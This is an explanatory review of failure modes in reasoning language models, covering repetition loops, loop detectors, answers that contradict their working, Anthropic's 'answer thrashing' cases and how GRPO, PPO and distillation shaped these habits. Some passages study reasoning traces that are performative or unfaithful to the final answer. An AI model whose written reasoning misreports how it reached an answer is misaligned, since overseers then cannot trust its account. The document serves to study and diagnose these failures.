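The frequency penalty halved accuracy on MATH500, but the presence penalty lowered scores by at most one point on two tests and raised them by four or five points on the others. Xie and colleagues conclude that penalties are too unpredictable to use, which is fair for the frequency penalty but less so for the presence penalty. Penalties are especially harmful in mathematics because a derivation has to reuse the same numbers and symbols, and the frequency penalty makes each reuse harder than the last.

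Mild penalties can fail to break a loop. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability a repeated token must reach before the loop locks. For example, subtracting up to 3 from a token's score raises that threshold under top-p sampling from 90% to about 99.5%, and the token's probability can still exceed it in a long loop. A penalty can guarantee an escape only if it keeps growing as the loop continues.

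DRY, a method popular among people who run models locally, tries to avoid the problem by penalizing repeated phrases instead of single tokens. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 by 2.5 to 14.2 points because it starts to act after only a few matching tokens. Chen and Wang's alternative penalizes a token only when the same 24 tokens have led to it at least twice before, and the penalty then grows rapidly. Across five models, it reduced the number of structured responses that looped to the length limit from 319 of 1,800 to 1. Math accuracy stayed at its normal level in the two models tested on math.

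Penalties can also damage other kinds of text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a strong repeat penalty to one of Google's Gemma 4 models and asked it to write a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code became increasingly garbled until it reached the length limit. After using the command `writeln!` several times, the model began to write `writable!`, which doesn't exist.

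Lazaridis and colleagues therefore changed the models themselves. Gemma 4 models tended to loop when asked for long factual lists. One model, asked for the 88 constellations, filled the last 41 places with "Volans". The researchers identified parts of each model that seemed to promote looping and weakened, removed or reversed them. On prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits, loops across four models fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses.

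When the researchers allowed longer responses, the two larger models' remaining failures often consisted of thousands of tokens of self-correction about the same uncertain fact, phrased differently each time. The edits had suppressed exact repetition but could not supply the missing fact. Any method that only blocks repeated words would have the same limit.

Training can also target the point where a loop begins. *Jais 3*, a 2026 report on a family of Arabic-focused models, describes a short training stage that uses the model's own loops. The token that started each loop serves as the wrong choice, and other tokens that the model had ranked as plausible serve as better ones. The aim is to make the model less likely to enter a loop, so that it doesn't need a penalty to get out.

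### Detecting loops from the hidden state

Another approach lets the model write normally and intervenes only when it seems to be stuck. Xie and colleagues built a detector called WordSaladChopper for three small models distilled from R1. They first used a separate language model to mark every paragraph that meant almost the same thing as an earlier one. Then they trained a simple classifier to tell whether the trace had entered a repetitive stretch, based on the hidden state at the end of a paragraph.

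For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right about 88% to 94% of the time in most tests, but only 78% of the time on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6. When it flags two long paragraphs in a row, or five short ones, the program cuts off the trace and adds a sentence about focusing on the core problem. The model then gets a few thousand more tokens to finish. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

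| Model | Temperature | Tokens, original | Tokens, with detector | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 0 | 23,449 | 10,004 | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 0.6 | 7,790 | 5,708 | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 0 | 12,974 | 6,027 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 0.6 | 6,201 | 5,345 | 43.4% | 43.4% |

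The detector saves the most tokens at temperature 0, a setting few people would use for these models. For the smaller model, raising the temperature to 0.6 saved more tokens than the detector did at temperature 0, and accuracy rose. At 0.6, the detector still saved 14% to 27% of tokens on this test with almost no loss of accuracy, though some traces fell into another loop after the cut.

Xie and colleagues say that a model is unlikely to escape this kind of repetition once it starts. Their data support this at temperature 0, where at least 80% of the paragraphs after it started were repetitive in every test. At temperature 0.6, however, only 14% of the 7-billion-parameter model's later paragraphs on AIME 2025 were repetitive, so it must often have escaped.

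Results from cutting traces without letting the model continue support the same conclusion. On AIME 2025, these cuts lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.9% to 29.2%, so nearly a quarter of its right answers had come from traces that the detector would have stopped as stuck. Letting the model continue after the cut recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

The paper also describes the models as "self-aware" of their repetition, which goes too far. Finding a signal in the hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it, and the same is true of the probes that predict whether an answer is right.

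Duan and colleagues tried to give a warning before the sentences start repeating. Their classifier gives each sentence *i* a score xᵢ, which is higher when the hidden state resembles that of a loop. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the scores:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The constant *r* is the average score in normal traces. The effect of a single high score soon fades because later sentences with normal scores pull the total back towards zero, but a series of high scores pushes the total up. The program raises an alarm when the total stays above a set threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

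Across eight models, this method predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before they began. This is more evidence that the reasoning starts repeating before the text does. But the method also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. About half of the test traces contained loops, far more than in ordinary use. If only 5% of traces looped, only about one alarm in seven would be correct, even for the model with the fewest false alarms.

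An early warning is still useful if acting on it does little harm. When Duan and colleagues detected a loop, they inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88% of cases when the early warning triggered the instruction, compared with 80% when the instruction came only after a sentence had repeated three times. Duan and colleagues did not report how many of the resulting answers were right.

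## Why would a model work out one answer and write another?

A model can write an answer that contradicts its working because it produces both one token at a time, and nothing forces them to agree. In three reasoning models from early 2025, this happened in about 1% to 5% of wrong answers to factual questions. The best-documented case comes from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had apparently memorized a wrong answer that its training had rewarded.

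### Three kinds of contradiction

The steps of a trace can contradict each other, as when one line gives x as 4 and a later line uses 5. The final answer can contradict the trace. A model can also write that the answer is 24, then give 48, point out the error, and give 48 again. Anthropic calls this behavior "answer thrashing".

Reasoning models are supposed to correct their mistakes, so a conflict between steps isn't always a fault. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer explanations, a judge therefore flags a step only if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges the conflict.

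Older definitions don't make that exception. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023), which predates reasoning models, counts reasoning as self-contradictory when it contains an error but leads to a correct answer. By that standard, a trace in which the model makes a mistake, fixes it and answers correctly would count as contradictory.

### Contradictions between steps

Nobody seems to have published a clear rate of unresolved contradictions between steps in the first reasoning models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applied five detectors to about 168,000 steps where a model's written reasoning did not match its internal state, and 15.5% of the detections were "contradictory states". Because the study included only mismatched steps, this figure can't show how often contradictions occur in ordinary traces.

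The most common detection, at 58%, was a step that looks like reasoning but seems to come after the model has settled on its answer. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. The share was 37.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the lowest among the models tested. If part of the written working has no influence on the answer, it can easily disagree with that answer.

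Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, deliberately provoked contradictions. They tested QwQ-32B, four models distilled from R1, and Skywork-OR1, which was made by further reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and inserted a false step into each trace. One type of step moved the option letters along by one, so that the text of option A now belonged to B. A model would be consistent if it either rejected the change and kept its original letter, or accepted the change and shifted its letter to match.

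On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models were consistent only 46% to 58% of the time on average. Many of the failures may have been harmless, because a model counts as inconsistent even if it leaves the false step uncorrected but ignores it and reaches the right answer.

The wording of the inserted step also mattered. QwQ-32B was consistent 40% of the time when the changed letters appeared as ordinary reasoning and 69% of the time when they appeared as a revision of earlier work. Announcing a correction therefore seems to affect what follows, even when the correction is false.

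### When the answer doesn't match the trace

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured naturally occurring mismatches between trace and answer. They collected wrong answers from three reasoning models on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each final answer agreed with the trace before it.

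| Model | Training | Mismatches among wrong answers, SimpleQA | Mismatches among wrong answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | Distillation only | 1.0% | 1.7% |

In one example, the distilled model was asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace, though it wrote that it was "not entirely confident", and then named Fred Hager in its final answer. When a trace ends this uncertainly, several names may still have a fair chance of appearing in the answer.

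These rates apply only to wrong answers. Combined with each model's accuracy, they imply that mismatches caused errors in between 0.3% and 4.3% of all answers from GLM-4-Z1-32B and DeepMath-Zero. That range excludes mismatches that happened to produce a right answer. The paper gives the distilled model's size as 7 billion parameters in one place and 32 billion in another.

Yao and colleagues suggest that training by reinforcement learning alone teaches a model the format of reasoning but not the link between reasoning and answer. DeepMath-Zero's high rate of mismatches fits this explanation, but it is a single model, and it differs from the others in size and base model. Even in DeepMath-Zero, mismatches were much rarer than repetition of the same flawed idea, which appeared in 15% to 18% of its wrong answers.

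### Changing the conclusion of a trace

In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the final answer followed it. Some of the new conclusions only stated that another option was correct, while others gave a plausible argument for it, written by GPT-4o-mini. The model then either answered immediately or first wrote an explanation, as it normally would. The table shows how often the answer matched the new conclusion on GPQA Diamond.

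| Model | Bare statement, immediate answer | Bare statement, explanation first | Plausible argument, immediate answer | Plausible argument, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 76.8% | 23.1% | 39.1% | 19.7% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | 46.7% | 24.3% | 60.2% | 54.3% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 40.5% | 17.4% | 62.6% | 42.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 11.7% | 17.3% | 27.7% | 21.5% |

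These figures greatly overstate how often the models would contradict their own traces. The new conclusion conflicted with everything before it, so ignoring it was often sensible, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment does show that the final answer depends on the earlier working and on anything the model writes after the trace ends, not only on the trace's last line.

The distilled models followed the new conclusion less often when they wrote an explanation first, which suggests that they partly solved the problem again while explaining it. QwQ sometimes did this too. On a question about a percentage of people in Tunisia, the trace ended with answer B, 39%. QwQ chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it cited a survey and chose A, 24%.

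Reinforcement learning seems to make models less likely to follow the conclusion stated in the trace. On a set of simpler factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model followed the new conclusion 82% of the time, compared with 50% for Skywork-OR1. Skywork-OR1 was made by training the distilled model further, so the difference probably comes from that extra training. Marjanović and colleagues found that it is also unclear how R1 itself arrives at a final answer when its lines of reasoning disagree.

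*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested newer models in conversations where an adversary kept pressing for a wrong option. Some traces still reached the right answer, but the model then gave a wrong one. Trying to fix this by regenerating the answer to match the trace lowered accuracy on both sets of questions. The trace also contained the adversary's option, so it was a poor guide for writing a new answer, although it was useful for detecting that something had gone wrong.

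### The triangle with two areas

The best-documented contradiction comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which is not a first-generation model. Anthropic describes it in the model's system card (February 2026), a long report on the model's abilities and risks. During training, the model had to find the area of a triangle, which it called S. It reached the equation

−(1/2) · S = −12

The model correctly multiplied both sides by −2 to get S = 24, then wrote that the area was 48. It noticed the error, commented "I keep writing 48 by accident", and made it again. Later attempts included capital letters, an apology and the line "I think a demon has possessed me". The final response again derived S = 24 but gave the area as 48 in its last line.

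This transcript contains all three kinds of contradiction. Its steps give S as both 48 and 24, its answer conflicts with its working, and the model repeatedly announces one number and then writes the other. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 had also thrashed during training.

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems where the label, the answer stored for grading, was wrong. The label for this problem was 48, so under an outcome reward, an attempt ending in 24 would score worse than one ending in 48, however good its reasoning. Training would then make the model more likely to answer 48 on this problem, while rewards on correctly labelled problems would keep strengthening the algebra that leads to 24.

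Such training could reinforce the contradiction. When the model correctly works out 24 and then writes 48, it earns the higher reward, so training makes the whole trace more probable, including the correct algebra. This would help explain why the model didn't learn a false derivation of 48 instead.

Which number the model writes also depends on where it is in the text. In the final response, 24 comes at the end of a line of algebra, where the preceding numbers make it very likely. The 48 comes after "The area of triangle XYZ is", which closely resembles the question and so may trigger the memorized answer. The trace doesn't always fit this pattern, since it also contains "S = 48" with a check mark beside it. Once 48 has appeared several times, repetition alone makes another 48 more likely.

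### Evidence for a memorized answer

Anthropic used two methods to look for a memorized answer inside the model. One was an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the model's features. These are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to something recognizable. The graph linked the written 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model hadn't started its working yet, so a mistake in the algebra can't have activated the feature.

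The other method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Anthropic applied it to the activity at one token of the problem statement. Its descriptions included "Classic geometry problem recognition" and a remark that the standard answer is 48.

Together, these results are good evidence that the model associated this problem with 48 before it began to solve it. They are weaker evidence of where the association came from, since the model could also have picked up 48 from a web page with a wrong solution or from a similar problem whose answer was 48. The evidence that it came from the reward is that this problem's label was wrong, and that Anthropic observed that thrashing often occurred where labels were wrong. A more direct test would be to correct the label, repeat the training and see whether the model then wrote 24.

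### Thrashing without a wrong label

Two months later, Anthropic revised its explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It had found thrashing in more varied situations, including on variable names in code. Graders don't check variable names against a label, so a wrong label can't be the direct cause in those cases. Anthropic now suggests that memorized sequences can cause thrashing, whether or not they are answers.

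*Answer Thrashing*, a web page about the phenomenon, describes two of the card's examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" when its reasoning led to 405 or 810. In the other, it tried to write the variable name `UseDefaultIfEmpty` and kept producing `UseFieldNameByDefault`. Both names sound like plausible program settings, so the model could easily have learned one so well that it wrote that one in place of the other.

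The broader explanation is plausible but has less evidence than the triangle case. Anthropic says the new examples suggest it, and the "say 48" feature came from one problem with a known wrong label. A memorized sequence also can't be the whole explanation, since models often write memorized phrases without getting stuck. Something else in the text must make a different output likely enough for the conflict to show.

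Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 0.03%. The model usually recovered and gave the right output, but sometimes it gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic did not expect thrashing to occur at any appreciable rate in ordinary use.

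This rate isn't comparable with the 1% to 5% that Yao and colleagues found, because theirs is a share of wrong answers only. Thrashing is also easier to notice than a silent change like the one in the jazz example, where the answer changed from one name to another without comment and a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

Anthropic also examined internal features related to emotion. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long traces that expressed no distress. In 40 examples from Mythos Preview, representations of stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong output and returned to normal once the model recovered. These findings show that the models' internal activity tracks emotional concepts that fit the text. A model might need that activity just to write frustrated sentences, so the findings don't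 establish that it feels anything.

### Other cases of memorized text winning

Memorized text could override instructions even before reasoning models existed. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task called Memo Trap, in which the model has to end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word. One prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", which normally ends with "fonder". In most of the model families tested, larger models gave the memorized ending more often, presumably because they had memorized such sayings better. These models wrote no working, so the task doesn't show whether memorized text can also override an answer the model has worked out.

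*ReverseMath* (2026) comes closer to the triangle case. It rewrites known mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, then checks whether models still give the original answer. In one example, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, then reached the old answer with a false equation, "100-|-1|=20". The left side equals 99. Unlike Opus 4.6, the model presented the result as if nothing were wrong.

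Models gave the original answer more often on older sets, such as MATH500 and variants of GSM8K, than on newer ones such as AIME 2025. *ReverseMath* takes this as consistent with memorization, since older problems are more likely to have been in the training data. Coincidence could also explain some of the difference, because many grade-school answers are small whole numbers, which a wrong answer is more likely to match by accident.

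### The seahorse emoji

A similar-looking failure became well known in 2025, when users asked chatbots for a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but GPT-5, Claude and other models replied that it did. They then printed a different emoji, called it a mistake and tried again. In one reply that a user posted, GPT-5 went through a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp and a horse before giving a jellyfish as its final answer, and then rejected that too.

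*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who points out that many people also falsely believe a seahorse emoji exists, so the models' training data may contain the same mistake. Alternatively, models and people may both infer it from the many other sea animals that have emoji. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* uses the logit lens to investigate why a model prints the wrong emoji and then keeps trying. The logit lens takes a model's internal state partway through its calculation and converts it into tokens as if the calculation were finished, which gives an idea of what output is forming.

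*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation of the last step. To write "hello", a model has to build an internal vector, or list of numbers, similar to the one that stands for the token "hello". The final layer scores every token in the vocabulary by how well its vector matches the one the model built. For the seahorse, the model builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches this combination, so the best match is a different emoji, such as a fish or a horse.

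Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model processes it like any other input and can correctly identify it as a horse, even though it couldn't predict that a horse would come out. The false belief remains, so another attempt seems reasonable, and the same thing happens again.

Thrashing has the same cycle of writing, noticing and retrying, but a different cause. Opus 4.6 could write 24, and did so many times in the same transcript, but a memorized 48 competed with it. The seahorse emoji is missing from the model's vocabulary. Correcting a wrong label might prevent thrashing on the triangle problem, and sampling the right answer by chance could end it at any point. Retrying can never produce a seahorse emoji, so the model can succeed only by abandoning the belief that one exists.

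## What in their training taught models these habits?

Reinforcement learning rewarded early reasoning models for right answers however they reached them, so it did not penalize pointless checks. Some versions of the training also penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. The models probably picked up the habit of writing "Wait" from text they had trained on earlier, and reinforcement learning made it more common. Distillation then passed the habit on to smaller models, which could copy the wording without being able to find mistakes.

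### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. At each step, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored every answer. GRPO then compared each answer's reward with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in the answer if Aᵢ is positive and lowers it if Aᵢ is negative.

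If 4 of the 16 answers are right, then, ignoring the reward for correct formatting, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with such updates for 10,400 steps, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward doesn't depend on length, order or readability. Because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, training makes any pointless checks in a right answer more probable, along with the steps that solved the problem. Right answers without those checks get the same credit, so training shouldn't favor pointless checks on average, but it doesn't remove them either.

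GRPO may also have made it easier for answers to grow long. In PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, developers usually subtract a small penalty from the reward at every token to keep the model close to a reference version of itself. These penalties add up over a long answer, and DeepSeek suggests that they can keep answers from growing. GRPO has a similar penalty but keeps it separate from the reward.

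### Why long wrong answers can cost less

In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified a bias in the standard GRPO formula. Leaving out the safeguards that keep each step small, training maximizes

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ

G is the number of answers to the question, |oᵢ| is the length of answer *i* in tokens, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its token *t* divided by the old one. The bias comes from the term 1/|oᵢ|, which divides an answer's advantage among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty is 0.01 per token over 100 tokens but only 0.001 per token over 1,000. Among right answers, short ones are reinforced more per token. Over many training steps, wrong answers should therefore grow longer and right ones shorter.

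The researchers tested this by training a small Qwen model on competition problems, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a corrected version. Answers got longer under both as rewards rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept getting longer after reward gains had slowed, while the corrected version limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. However, the corrected version also dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

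It is less clear that this bias shaped R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole answer and does not divide by length. The bias should also have lengthened wrong answers more than right ones, but both were about eight times as long in R1-Zero as in the base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that, on 500 competition problems, right answers averaged 621 characters in the base model and 4,965 in R1-Zero, while wrong ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero solved harder problems than the base model could and the averages leave out answers that hit the length limit.

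Later papers also suggest that the effect in GRPO is small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers have opposite effects of about equal size. In the example with 16 answers, the four right ones have a total advantage of +6.9 and the twelve wrong ones −6.9. *R²PO* (2026) found a slight change in the predicted direction in a test on only 100 grade-school problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212.

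A reward for right answers alone can leave a model writing far more than it needs, even when the loss doesn't favor long wrong answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used a loss that averages over all the tokens in a group instead of dividing by each answer's own length. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained this way, averaged over 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and solved 19.5% of the problems. The best version trained with a length penalty solved 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens.

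### Do negative rewards make answers longer?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that wrong answers drive length up, but they dispute the reason. They point out that the total penalty doesn't fall with length, because a longer answer has more tokens to penalize. A penalty of 0.01 on each of 100 tokens adds up to 1, and so does a penalty of 0.001 on each of 1,000 tokens. This is correct, but the argument they criticize is about how strongly training pushes on each token, and that push does weaken as answers get longer.

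One proposed explanation is that when an answer is wrong, GRPO lowers the probability of the token that ends it, making the model less likely to stop at that point. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same update also lowers the probability of the words that kept the answer going.

They have a more exact result for PPO, which uses a second model to predict the final reward as the answer unfolds. In the usual setup, credit for the final reward fades by 5% with each token, counting back from the end. The average loss per token is then roughly proportional to

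−R / (T · (1 − λ))

T is the length of the answer, R is the final reward minus the second model's last prediction, and λ, usually 0.95, sets how quickly the credit fades. Training minimizes the loss. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the expression equals 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so training favors longer answers. It favors shorter ones when the answer is right, because R is then positive.

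The T in this expression comes from averaging the loss over the answer's length. PPO's formula doesn't include this averaging, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found it in all five open-source PPO programs it examined. So the two papers describe much the same bias for PPO.

To test the effect of constant failure, Fatemi and colleagues trained the smallest model distilled from R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Under PPO, with a reward of −0.5 for each wrong answer, the model's answers grew longer as the loss fell, but under GRPO they shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model then affects training, and that penalty is probably lower for short answers. Unsolvable problems could therefore have lengthened the answers of models trained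 with PPO, but they are unlikely to explain why R1-Zero's answers grew, because DeepSeek trained it with GRPO.

### Where did "Wait" come from?

DeepSeek presents self-checking as a skill that emerged in R1-Zero during reinforcement learning. The competing view is that training only amplified an existing habit, since the base model already sometimes wrote words like "wait".

DeepSeek's main evidence is a count of words during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and answers immediately got much longer, which could explain part of the spike. Over all of training, the count of ten reflective words, including "but", "check" and "wait", rose five- to sevenfold. If this is a count per answer, the words may not have come to make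 up a larger share of the text, since R1-Zero's answers to competition problems became about eight times as long.

*DeepSeek-R1* also gives some support to the amplification view. It acknowledges that the base model's training data contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Differences between model families are also consistent with this view. Before any reinforcement learning, Llama models often write "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tend to use phrases such as "double-check". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that these habits come from the text each family was trained on.

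*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of existing habits by giving two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on the game Countdown. The player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

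The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' responses:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Even before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on traces that displayed the behaviors, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Traces that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, while traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30% to 35% accuracy. Further training on web mathematics rich in the four behaviors also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, but training on similar text without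 them did not.

After Llama had learned all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but made the other two less frequent. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped commenting on failed attempts and just tried one combination after another. So this kind of training can remove the wording of a check when the wording isn't needed.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning builds on habits a model already has, but they don't rule out that it could also create new ones. Countdown is also unusually well suited to checking, because simple arithmetic shows whether an attempt has worked. R1-Zero's training probably amplified existing habits too, but nobody can test this by rerunning it from a base model that has never seen the word "wait" used this way.

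R1's wording has a more direct source than R1-Zero's. The people and models that cleaned up R1's first training traces gave them a conversational, first-person style, and DeepSeek preferred traces that included reflection and verification. DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid reasoning style mainly to these choices.

### Copying the form of checking

In distillation, the student model learns to predict "Wait" like any other token. The teacher may write it because its internal state reflects a possible error. A student that can't detect the error can still learn to write the word about as often as the teacher does, but not necessarily in the right places. Pipis and colleagues explain looping in distilled students by the same kind of imperfect copying.

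Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested what students learn from traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained other copies of the model on damaged versions of those traces. In some versions, they altered the content but kept the steps in order. In others, they deleted steps, shuffled them or swapped in steps from other traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

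| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Half of the digits randomized | 64.2% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

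Damaging the structure wiped out the benefit of training, while moderate damage to the content left most of it. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn mainly from the structure of a trace. Content still matters, since randomizing every digit ruined the model. The small differences in the table are uncertain. For example, three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points the model lost by training on wrong answers.

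The students trained on broken traces show that a model can easily learn the wording of self-checking without learning to check its work. The model trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5%.

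The model trained by ordinary distillation, which uses undamaged traces, gained almost ten points, so it evidently learned something useful. It also picked up the wording, going from essentially none of these words to an average of 261 per response on AIME 2024. But copying good examples doesn't guarantee good checking. Kang and colleagues added more successful corrections to their training traces and saw no clear improvement.

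### Hard problems and few examples of stopping

The mathematics problems DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning ranged from regional contests to international olympiads. A model's first answer to such problems is often wrong, so responses that include another check or approach will sometimes earn a reward that shorter ones miss. A model trained this way learns to keep working after its first answer, and may do so on easy problems too.

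GRPO can't correct this on questions that the model always gets right. Suppose it answers 2+3 correctly 16 times out of 16, once in 39 tokens and once in 901. All 16 advantages are zero, so training doesn't favor the short answer over the long one. Fatemi and colleagues saw learning stall this way when a model had mastered all eight of its training problems.

Distilled models had few short examples to copy. In the data DeepSeek used to train its distilled models, the mathematics samples averaged 6,094 tokens and the programming samples 7,436. DeepSeek added short traces for sums like 1+1, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't report how many.

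A model trained on hard problems can still adjust the length of its responses to difficulty. Li and colleagues also chose difficult problems for their training traces, and their student wrote 3,972 tokens on MATH500 and 15,902 on the much harder AIME 2024. The original model had written 684 and 825. Training seems to have made every response longer, with a larger increase on harder tests, but Li and colleagues didn't test the student on elementary sums.

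The difficulty of the training problems can also affect whether answers get longer or shorter. Fatemi and colleagues trained the smallest distilled model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved in 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts. With both PPO and GRPO, its answers got shorter on every set as its accuracy rose. When it was trained with PPO on problems it never solved, its answers got longer. But this model already wrote long traces, and four problems is a tiny training set. A better test of the missing easy examples would be to train one model only on hard problems and another on a mixture of hard problems and short, easy ones, and then ask both to compute 2+3.

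### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed part of the training and compared the results. Correlations are weaker evidence, and some causes rest mainly on an argument about how training works. None of these experiments retrained o1, QwQ-32B-Preview or R1-Zero, so the direct evidence for even the best-supported causes comes only from other, mostly smaller, models.

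| Proposed cause | Type of evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores length | Intervention | Adding a length penalty shortened answers |
| The loss divides by answer length | Intervention; only argument for R1-Zero | The corrected loss restrained length but changed two terms at once |
| Constant negative rewards | Intervention, for PPO only | Answers grew on four unsolved problems, but shrank under GRPO |
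| Reinforcement learning amplifies existing checks | Intervention; correlation for R1-Zero | Teaching Llama to check and backtrack changed what it later learned |
| Students copy the form of checking | Intervention | Shuffled traces produced "Wait" with nothing to correct |
| Training includes too few examples of stopping | Mostly argument | No direct comparison of training with and without short, easy examples |
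| Wrong answer labels cause thrashing | Correlation | Thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong labels |

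## Which training methods reduced the failures, and at what cost?

Training models to prefer shorter correct answers cut token use by roughly a third to a half and usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. Accuracy tended to fall more on hard problems. Most researchers measured only length and accuracy, so there is little evidence on whether the same training reduced loops or contradictions.

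### Preferring the model's own short answers

Chen and colleagues could train QwQ-32B-Preview to give shorter responses using only its own outputs, because its shortest correct response to a problem was, on average, less than half as long as its longest correct one.

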